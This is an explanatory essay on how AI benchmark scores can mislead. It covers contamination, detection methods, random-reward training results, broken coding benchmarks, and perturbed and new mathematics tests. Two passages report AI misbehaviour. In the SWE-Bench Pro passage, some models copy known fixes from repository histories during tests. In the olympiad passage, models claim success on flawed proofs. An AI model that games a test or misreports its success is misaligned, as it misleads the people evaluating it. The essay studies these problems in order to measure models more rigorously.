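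Tokens, price and elapsed time measure different things, so the safest practice is to publish all three, with token counts split into input and output and the price given as of the day of the run. Readers can then use the token counts to update the price.

Hidden reasoning makes the count harder to check. Several providers do not show a model's full chain of thought. Guedes de Souza and Panisson excluded dedicated reasoning models such as o1, partly because a limit on visible output may not restrict hidden reasoning. Providers usually bill for hidden tokens, so a tester can often report the total even when they can't read the tokens. If a product makes several attempts internally and returns one answer, an outsider may see only the price and the delay.

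A model may use a large budget because the task is large, rather than because it relies on brute force. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take more work for people too. It suggests plotting a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If that fraction stays constant as tasks get longer, the model is simply doing more work. If a higher score requires the fraction to climb toward or past the human cost, the gain can't be repeated many times without large increases in spending. In AISI's data, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, which supports the comparison with people. So far AISI has tested this only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks depart widely from the trend.

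## Could the model have seen the test questions?

Repeated runs, matched conditions and equal budgets make a score more reliable, but a model may still have achieved it by remembering the answers. This can happen when test material is in the training data, and some forms of this contamination undermine a claim about reasoning more than others.

### From exact copies to answers looked up during the test

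The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of the question and its answer in the training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B the opening words of a MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continued the same words with a different question, about divisors.

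Training data can also contain a test question in other words. Liang, Chen and colleagues call this variant contamination in *DVD* (2026). In one of their examples, "16 students took part in a competition" becomes "A group of sixteen participants joined a contest". They trained models only on rewritten questions, and the models' accuracy on the original questions still rose well above what it would have been without contamination.

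Some of their rewritten questions also have new numbers, and so a new answer. A model can't solve the original by repeating that answer, so it has to apply a method it has learned. This is closer to practicing a question type, as students do with past exam papers. Such practice is legitimate, but it supports the narrower claim that the model can handle familiar kinds of problems. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose skill seems to be partly of this sort. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short computer program as part of its solution. It stayed accurate when the numbers in well-known problems changed, but stopped writing programs when the same problems came with a different story.

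Finally, a model with tools may find the answer during the test. Software repair benchmarks use bugs that human programmers have already fixed, and a project's change history may include the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from these histories. When Epoch AI runs a related benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, it blocks network access and removes any history later than the buggy version. Researchers can detect this kind of copying by checking the log of the model's actions, but not by searching its training data.

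How much exposure raises the score depends on how well the model would have done without it. If a share c of the questions is exposed, and exposure raises the chance of success on them from a to b, the score rises by c(b − a). Suppose 20% of the questions are exposed and the model gets 95% of those right. Its score rises by 13 percentage points if it would otherwise have solved 30% of them, but by only 1 point if it would have solved 90%.

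Contamination weakens a claim that a model reasons more than a claim that it is useful. An answer the model could have recalled is hardly evidence that it reasoned, but someone who asks a question with a published answer is well served by a model that remembers it. A contaminated score may still overstate how useful the model will be on a company's private code, for which no one has published fixes.

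### Detection methods and their blind spots

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Only people with access to the data can do this, and a search for identical wording misses paraphrases and translations. Finding a copy also doesn't show that it affected the score. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan therefore compared performance on programming problems that closely resembled the training data with performance on problems that did not. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the two groups. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since problems that resemble a lot of existing text are often routine and easier.

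Near copies of test questions can enter the training data even when a developer trains only on permitted material. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba acknowledged in its own report on Qwen2.5-Math that contamination was possible, because the training and validation questions in the MATH collection are so similar.

People without access to the training data can show a model the first part of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest. Wu and colleagues did this with several benchmarks, always taking the model's most likely next token. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question word for word.

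| Questions completed exactly, in percent | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: first 80% shown | First 60% | First 40% | Llama 3.1 8B: first 80% shown | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

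A model can sometimes guess the last fifth of a question. Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions when shown the first 80% of each, although the exam is newer than the model. Completing questions from shorter openings is better evidence that a model has seen them, because no one could guess 39% of MATH-500 questions word for word from their first 40%. Robert and Qader (2026) write in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that some models complete half of AIME 2024 from memory. In the data from Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed half only when shown 80% of each question, and completed six of the 30 when shown 60%.

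Tu and colleagues extended the test to a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each question, it produced the right final answer for 58% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. They also tested whether Qwen models are better at completing questions in general. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23% exactly, a Llama model 20%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12%, so a general ability to complete questions doesn't explain the large advantage on MATH-500.

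A model's ability to complete test questions is strong evidence that it was exposed to them. Failure is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model that learned from a paraphrase may know the answer without being able to recite the original wording. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses this kind of overlap.

Researchers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests that memory helped with the older ones. But the newer questions may just be harder, as AIME 2025 was for most models, so it helps to check whether other models' scores drop too. A new question may also closely resemble an old one, and a stated cutoff may not cover data that the developer added in later stages of training. The comparison also goes out of date. AIME 2025 was new to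 the Qwen2.5 models, but it is now almost two years old and could be in the training data of any model released in late 2026.

Liang and colleagues designed their method, DVD, to detect rephrased questions. The software asks the model the same question 50 times with random sampling. For each answer, it takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, and divides by the answer's length in tokens, T:

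D = (1/T) Σ log p(token)

The contamination score is the variance of D across the 50 answers. The idea is that D should vary more for a question the model has seen than for an unfamiliar one, because the model sometimes follows a remembered solution and sometimes departs from it.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on rewritten questions from a mathematics benchmark and a general one. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated question gets a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. DVD scored between 0.67 and 0.77. Several older methods were close to 0.5. Another, Min-K%++, did fairly well in mathematics but scored between 0.36 and 0.46 on the general questions, which is worse than guessing. Min-K%++ slightly outscored DVD in one of the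 16 comparisons, 0.681 to 0.667, although Liang and colleagues say that DVD beat every older method throughout.

An AUC of 0.75 is too low to identify individual questions reliably. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are contaminated, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions would flag 45 of them and only about 24 of the contaminated ones.

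The method has other weaknesses. It needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Answers to open-ended questions can vary for reasons unrelated to contamination, so a question the model never saw can look contaminated. Liang and colleagues also created the contamination in short, concentrated training runs. A paraphrase among trillions of tokens of web text may leave a fainter trace, and later training may weaken it further. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), most detection scores fell after reinforcement learning.

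### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Contamination became central to a dispute in 2025, when Shao and colleagues showed that rewards unrelated to correctness could raise a model's mathematics score. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same practice question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of math problems and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

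| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On a test of 500 questions, these gains are far too large to be chance, although Chandak and colleagues objected that part of them may reflect a low starting score. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rules changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random rewards generally failed to help Llama models and OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

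Wu and colleagues argued that the random rewards had drawn out memorized answers. They repeated the experiment on MATH-500 and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have seen. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate.

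They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and held back 300 of each for testing. The answers often had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been earned. They gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

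where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this reward the model improved steadily, and its results overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable improvement. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if ability were the cause, random rewards should also have worked on the new problems. The evidence that Qwen models had seen MATH-500 is very strong, but this argument is weaker. The new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as age. They require long calculations but no interpretation, so a habit that helps with competition questions might not help with them.

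Shao and colleagues had proposed such a habit, writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it also wrote a prediction of the output. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

One experiment tested whether the code mattered by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6 points. Another experiment withheld rewards from any answer containing the word "python". The gain from rewarding boxed answers then disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers persisted on MATH-500, so the coding habit can't be the whole explanation.

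Both teams trace the effect of the coin toss to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel on average while the probability stays within the limits. If it drifts below the lower limit, the average push is upward, and if it drifts above the upper limit, the average push is downward. A token with a probability of 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so only the upward correction remains. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two corrections balance.

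Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. According to Wu and colleagues, this is the remembered answer on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues, who made clipping central to the February 2026 revision of their paper, think it is a way of solving problems, such as writing code. The two explanations are hard to separate because the remembered solutions may themselves contain code. Wu and colleagues saw Qwen models write Python even when given only part of a question, and took this as a sign that the training data included worked solutions.

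Later studies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the view that random rewards lead a model to retrieve stored answers. The best evidence that they reinforce existing habits comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when each string came with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but the result was very different with the strings alone. The training material contained no mathematics problems, so the instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that the updates then reinforced. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

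*Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds a third explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memory and habit probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. Under either explanation, a 20-point rise on MATH-500 is not evidence that a training method taught a Qwen model to reason. To show that, a developer needs to beat random rewards, use questions newer than the model and repeat the result with another model family.

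### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

These experiments used small models that anyone can download, but the leading commercial models have also memorized test material. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the project's code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the model's change solves the problem without breaking anything else. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

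OpenAI first examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. For one bug, a correct solution failed unless it happened to include a function called "get_annotation".
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
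- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 of all 500 tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best published score.

These faults make memory of the original fix especially useful, because the fix reveals the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task didn't ask for. The model's chain of thought included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which matches the published release notes. Passing the task this way shows knowledge of the project's history more than skill in working out a repair, although a human expert might have the same knowledge and it would be useful at work.

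OpenAI then looked for memorized solutions in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It used GPT-5 to prompt each model in different ways for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solution, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's text and the exact lines that the fix changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

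This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. Readers therefore can't tell from this evidence how many points memory added, or whether it helped one company's model more than another's.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249.

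The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks solved, in eight months. But the engineers found only 482 tasks sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some of these have tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes to explain. The model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the engineers may have judged some workable tasks too harshly.

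### What a contaminated score is still worth

Contamination doesn't always change a score much. A strong model gains little from seeing questions it could have solved anyway, and a model may not remember a question that appeared only once in a vast training set. In other cases, the effect could be large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 41.2% of MATH-500 questions when given only the first 40% of each one. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, it scored 64.3% on the complete questions. So up to about two thirds of its correct answers could have come from memory, though it could presumably have solved some of those questions anyway.

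Rankings may still be correct even when the scores are too high. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did better than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With correct rewards, it also exceeded the best of its 16 earlier attempts, which Llama did not. But this is only one comparison, between a model specialized in mathematics and a general one. Inflated scores are more likely to misrank similar models. If two models would each solve 60% of a test unseen, but one has seen a fifth of the questions and answers 95% of those correctly, that model will score 7 points higher.

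Every available detection method misses some kinds of exposure, so a test that finds nothing does not rule it out. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together. They want developers to search the training data for close matches where they can, to show models question openings of several lengths, and to report at least one benchmark whose questions the model cannot complete. They would treat scores on contaminated benchmarks as measurements of memory. Newly written questions avoid much of the problem if their writers keep them private until the test.

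Developers have begun to mention contamination when they publish scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put an asterisk next to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its April 2026 launch announcement, noting that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Such notes warn readers but give no estimate of how far to discount the score.

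Ganhotra asks for a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. A lower second score would not prove that memory had helped, because the flagged problems may also be easier. But if one model leads another on the full benchmark, and removing the flagged problems sharply lowers only the leader's score, memory probably contributed to its lead.

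## Do altered, new or unsolved problems tell reasoning from recall?

A tester who can't search a model's training data can still test for recall by changing the questions. Suppose a model has correctly answered a school problem about 31 building blocks and 8 stuffed animals. If it worked the answer out, it should do about as well with different numbers, because the method is the same, but if it recalled the answer, it should fail. Newly written problems of equal difficulty serve the same purpose, as do research problems that nobody has solved.

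A drop in the score can have other causes. The new numbers may be harder to add or multiply. The new wording may be ambiguous, so that a careful reader could defend the "wrong" answer. The gap may also be due to chance, especially if there were few original questions.

Even if a model's score doesn't drop when problems are altered, that is weak evidence that it can find a method on its own, because new numbers prevent it from recalling the answer but not the method. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may solve it by habit.

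### Newly written twins of school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a replica of the GSM8K collection of school problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a quality review. The researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

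They also tested whether the new GSM1k problems were as hard as the GSM8K ones. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. The second test was too small to detect a slight difference, but it gave no sign that the new problems were harder.

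The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The standard error of a gap between tests of this size is at most about 2 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The drop also tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as one would expect if they had trained on it.

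The leading models of 2024 scored little or no lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had trained on it. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, as it lost 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them without having seen them before.

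### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

A few months later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple reached a much harsher conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. For a second test, GSM-NoOp, they added a sentence that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

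| Accuracy in percent | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names in problems affected scores less than changing the numbers. They suggested that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

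The evidence from changing names and numbers is weak. Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 points, but its score on the original questions comes from only 100 of them and has a standard error of 3.2 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated that score as exact when they tested whether the 50 scores on the altered questions differed from it. The average of the 50 has a standard error of only about half a point, so almost any drop looks significant.

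ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores with a test that allows for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and the altered questions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, and one, the base version of Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. The models as a group showed some decline, but the evidence for it was weak. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions and doubt that extensive testing would add much.

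Two of the four significant results may be reporting errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table of full results, five models have exactly the same score and standard deviation on the altered questions as their instruction-tuned versions. This is implausible for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B scored 61% and 74% on the original questions, but both scored 74.6% on the altered ones. The same versions of Gemma 7B scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but both scored 25.6% on the altered ones. Someone probably entered one version's results for both. If so, the base Llama model's apparent improvement and the base Gemma model's 24-point drop are not real.

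Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by rerunning 20 of the models. They also accounted for the template each original question shares with its 50 variants, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Eight models showed a significant change, whereas chance alone would produce about one false positive in 20 tests at the 5% level. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

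They also found that the new numbers were larger. Take a GSM8K question about a collection of 62 toys, which includes 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. The rest are bouncy balls, and the task is to find how many there are. The answer is 14. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't even reproduce the original question. Długosz and colleagues measured the load that numbers place on a model by adding up their logarithms:

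γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum covers the whole numbers written as digits in the question. The original toy problem has a γ of 5.1. A variant with 80 blocks, 40 animals, 60 rings and 300 toys in total has a γ of 7.8, although the method is the same. After the researchers controlled for γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how much harder the arithmetic became in the toy problem. Phi-3.5-mini had an estimated 86.6% chance of getting all three additions and subtractions right with numbers close to the originals, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than one point.

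Whether an arithmetic slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on definition. Długosz and colleagues say it doesn't, because the model may have found the right sequence of operations. When they had the models write short programs so that a computer would do the arithmetic, the drop disappeared for Phi-2, so its weakness was probably in calculation. For two other models, the only explanation they found was reliance on patterns learned in training. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters and were already old, so these results don't describe the leading models of 2026.

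### Were the irrelevant sentences irrelevant?

The statistical criticism does not apply to the irrelevant-sentence test. All 25 models did significantly worse on it, and GPT-4o lost 32 points. The main objection to this test is that a reasonable reader might think some of the sentences mattered.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting sentences for 945 questions. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added sentences to be truly irrelevant. In one that passed, a worker had taken unpaid leave in February, but the question was about a later month. In one that failed, officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and reclassified them as two-pointers,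 which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 questions that passed, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

GPT-4o's drop disappeared too, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous questions must account for much of the drop in the new test. They may account for less of it in Apple's test, because Apple's sentences may have been clearer. The kiwi question isn't very ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. In another of Apple's examples, o1-preview had to work out what someone should pay now, given current prices and the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. It reduced the current prices by 10%, a mistake that ambiguity doesn't explain.

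The filter may also have made the test easier, because a language model chose which sentences to keep and may have kept those that are easy for language models to ignore. A second model, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%. The two selections often differed, but the drops were not significant under either. With 117 questions, the test could still miss a drop of a few points, but it does rule out anything like the 2024 collapse on clearly irrelevant sentences.

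### Contests newer than the model

Altered problems keep the original method, so a model that has practised it has an advantage. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore used problems from mathematics contests, whose organisers check that the problems are original. The project, run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested models within hours or days of each contest. By late 2025, it had tested more than 50 models and used 162 problems from seven competitions. Each model normally attempted every problem four times.

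The project also used human contestants' results to adjust for AIME 2025 being harder than AIME 2024. If the top 1% of contestants lost five points between the two years, a model at their level should also lose about five. Many models instead scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest that is less likely to be in training data. With 30 problems per exam, the gap for any single model is uncertain, but the contrast between the contests is good evidence that models had seen AIME 2024.

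Even new contests contain familiar material. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 had appeared online in a similar form, compared with one of 30 on HMMT 2025. These were mostly the easier problems, and the researchers judged that this overlap did not affect the overall results.

GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests from 2025 that asked only for a final answer. It scored 95.0% on AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for human contestants in the top 1%. GPT-5 came out after these contests, so contamination is possible, but models released before the contests also did well, and recall of the answers can't explain their results. These scores don't show whether the models could justify their answers.

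### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems that require full proofs and are worth seven points each. Contestants qualify through AIME and other exams. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release and added newer models later, 11 in total. Four graders with olympiad experience marked the proofs, two to each problem, and gave partial credit for real progress.

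No model averaged more than 12.6 of the 42 points (30%), and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.5%, although it later scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 in MathArena's tests.

One problem shows why the two kinds of test can give such different results. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(1/(n + 1)) · Σ C(n, i)^k

is a whole number for every positive integer n, where the sum runs over i from 0 to n. Setting n = 2 gives (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. A contestant who tries this one case can guess the answer, all even k, and would get full marks on a test that checks only the final answer. The difficult part is proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the seven points for this problem. QwQ did work out that even values of k satisfy the condition, but then gave "2" as its final answer, apparently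 because its training had taught it to finish with a single number in a box.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. Some essential steps were also labelled trivial, and some general rules rested only on a few small cases. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' answers nearly always included a claim of success.

The gap between the two scores overstates the difference between finding answers and proving them, because USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems. Some of the low scores may also reflect what a model wrote rather than what it could prove. When MathArena tested models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), many of the initial responses from xAI's Grok 4 were little more than a final answer. Grok 4 earned 5 of the 42 points, after scoring above 90% on AIME and HMMT. Its IMO score is stronger evidence that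 it didn't produce proofs in this test than that it couldn't.

### How quickly later models caught up

Petrov and colleagues saw their results as evidence of substantial limits in the models of the time. Those limits did not last long. According to LLM Stats, a website that collects test scores, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy later reached 61.9% on the same USAMO problems, though they were public by then. In MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO, the best score was GPT-5's 38%, which required the model to write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best one itself. The low scores in that test did not show the limit of what AI could do in July 2025. Google DeepMind announced that month that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad, an announcement cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025).

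In March 2026, MathArena tested models on the new USAMO. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% (40 of 42 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The problems were new, so GPT-5.4 could not have recalled their solutions.

A jury of three language models graded these proofs, so the scores call for some caution. Petrov and colleagues had also tried model graders, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution. Two of their three graders inflated scores by up to 22 times. The third, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but gave OpenAI's models 41% more points. The 2026 graders were newer models from several companies, and that mix should reduce such bias. The wide spread of scores also suggests that the jury did not simply accept every proof.

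Contests soon became too easy to separate the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena stopped using them and now draws its questions from recent research papers, with new editions most months. In its main test, ArXivMath, models must find a result that a paper has just established. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that resolved an open problem. Models can run calculations but cannot use the internet, where they could look up the paper. Models have scored about the same on editions from before and after their own release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect.

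OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has an expected score of 80.6% across the current tests, compared with a little under 20% for GPT-5, the best model a year earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, has 54%. The questions in these tests are much less like school exercises than those in GSM8K, though ArXivMath still checks only the final answer.

Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, asks for proofs of false statements. One question requests a proof that a certain type of algebraic structure exists in which two randomly chosen elements commute with a probability of exactly 1/17, a claim that recent research has refuted. A model that imitates the style of a proof will tend to write one anyway, while a model that follows the logic should get stuck or find the error. The grader only has to check whether the response claims to prove the statement, since any such proof must be wrong.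 GPT-6.1 Sol never did so on the August edition, and it presented all its wrong answers on that month's ArXivMath as guesses. The models in the 2025 olympiad study, by contrast, almost always presented their attempts as successful.

### When "unsolved" meant "not found yet"

Unsolved problems seem to offer the cleanest test, because there is no solution to recall, provided somebody has established that they are unsolved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which of them are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved several of the open problems. The model had instead found published papers that already contained solutions. Bloom pointed out that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and the executive deleted the post.

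Finding those papers was useful, since specialists had overlooked them, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than an ability to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the published proofs were presumably correct, so only a search for earlier work could have revealed it. Such a search is also needed when a model has no internet access, because it may have been trained on an obscure paper that contains the solution.

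First Proof, the project behind the ten unpublished problems mentioned earlier, does not rely on such a list, because experts already know that each problem has a solution. In the first round, in February 2026, companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, but outsiders could see little of how those systems worked. The second round, in June, accepted only publicly available models and had stricter rules. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI and three academic groups took part.

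Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, roughly the standard a journal uses to accept a paper with small revisions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, and a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. The counts are ranges because some proofs were close to the threshold.

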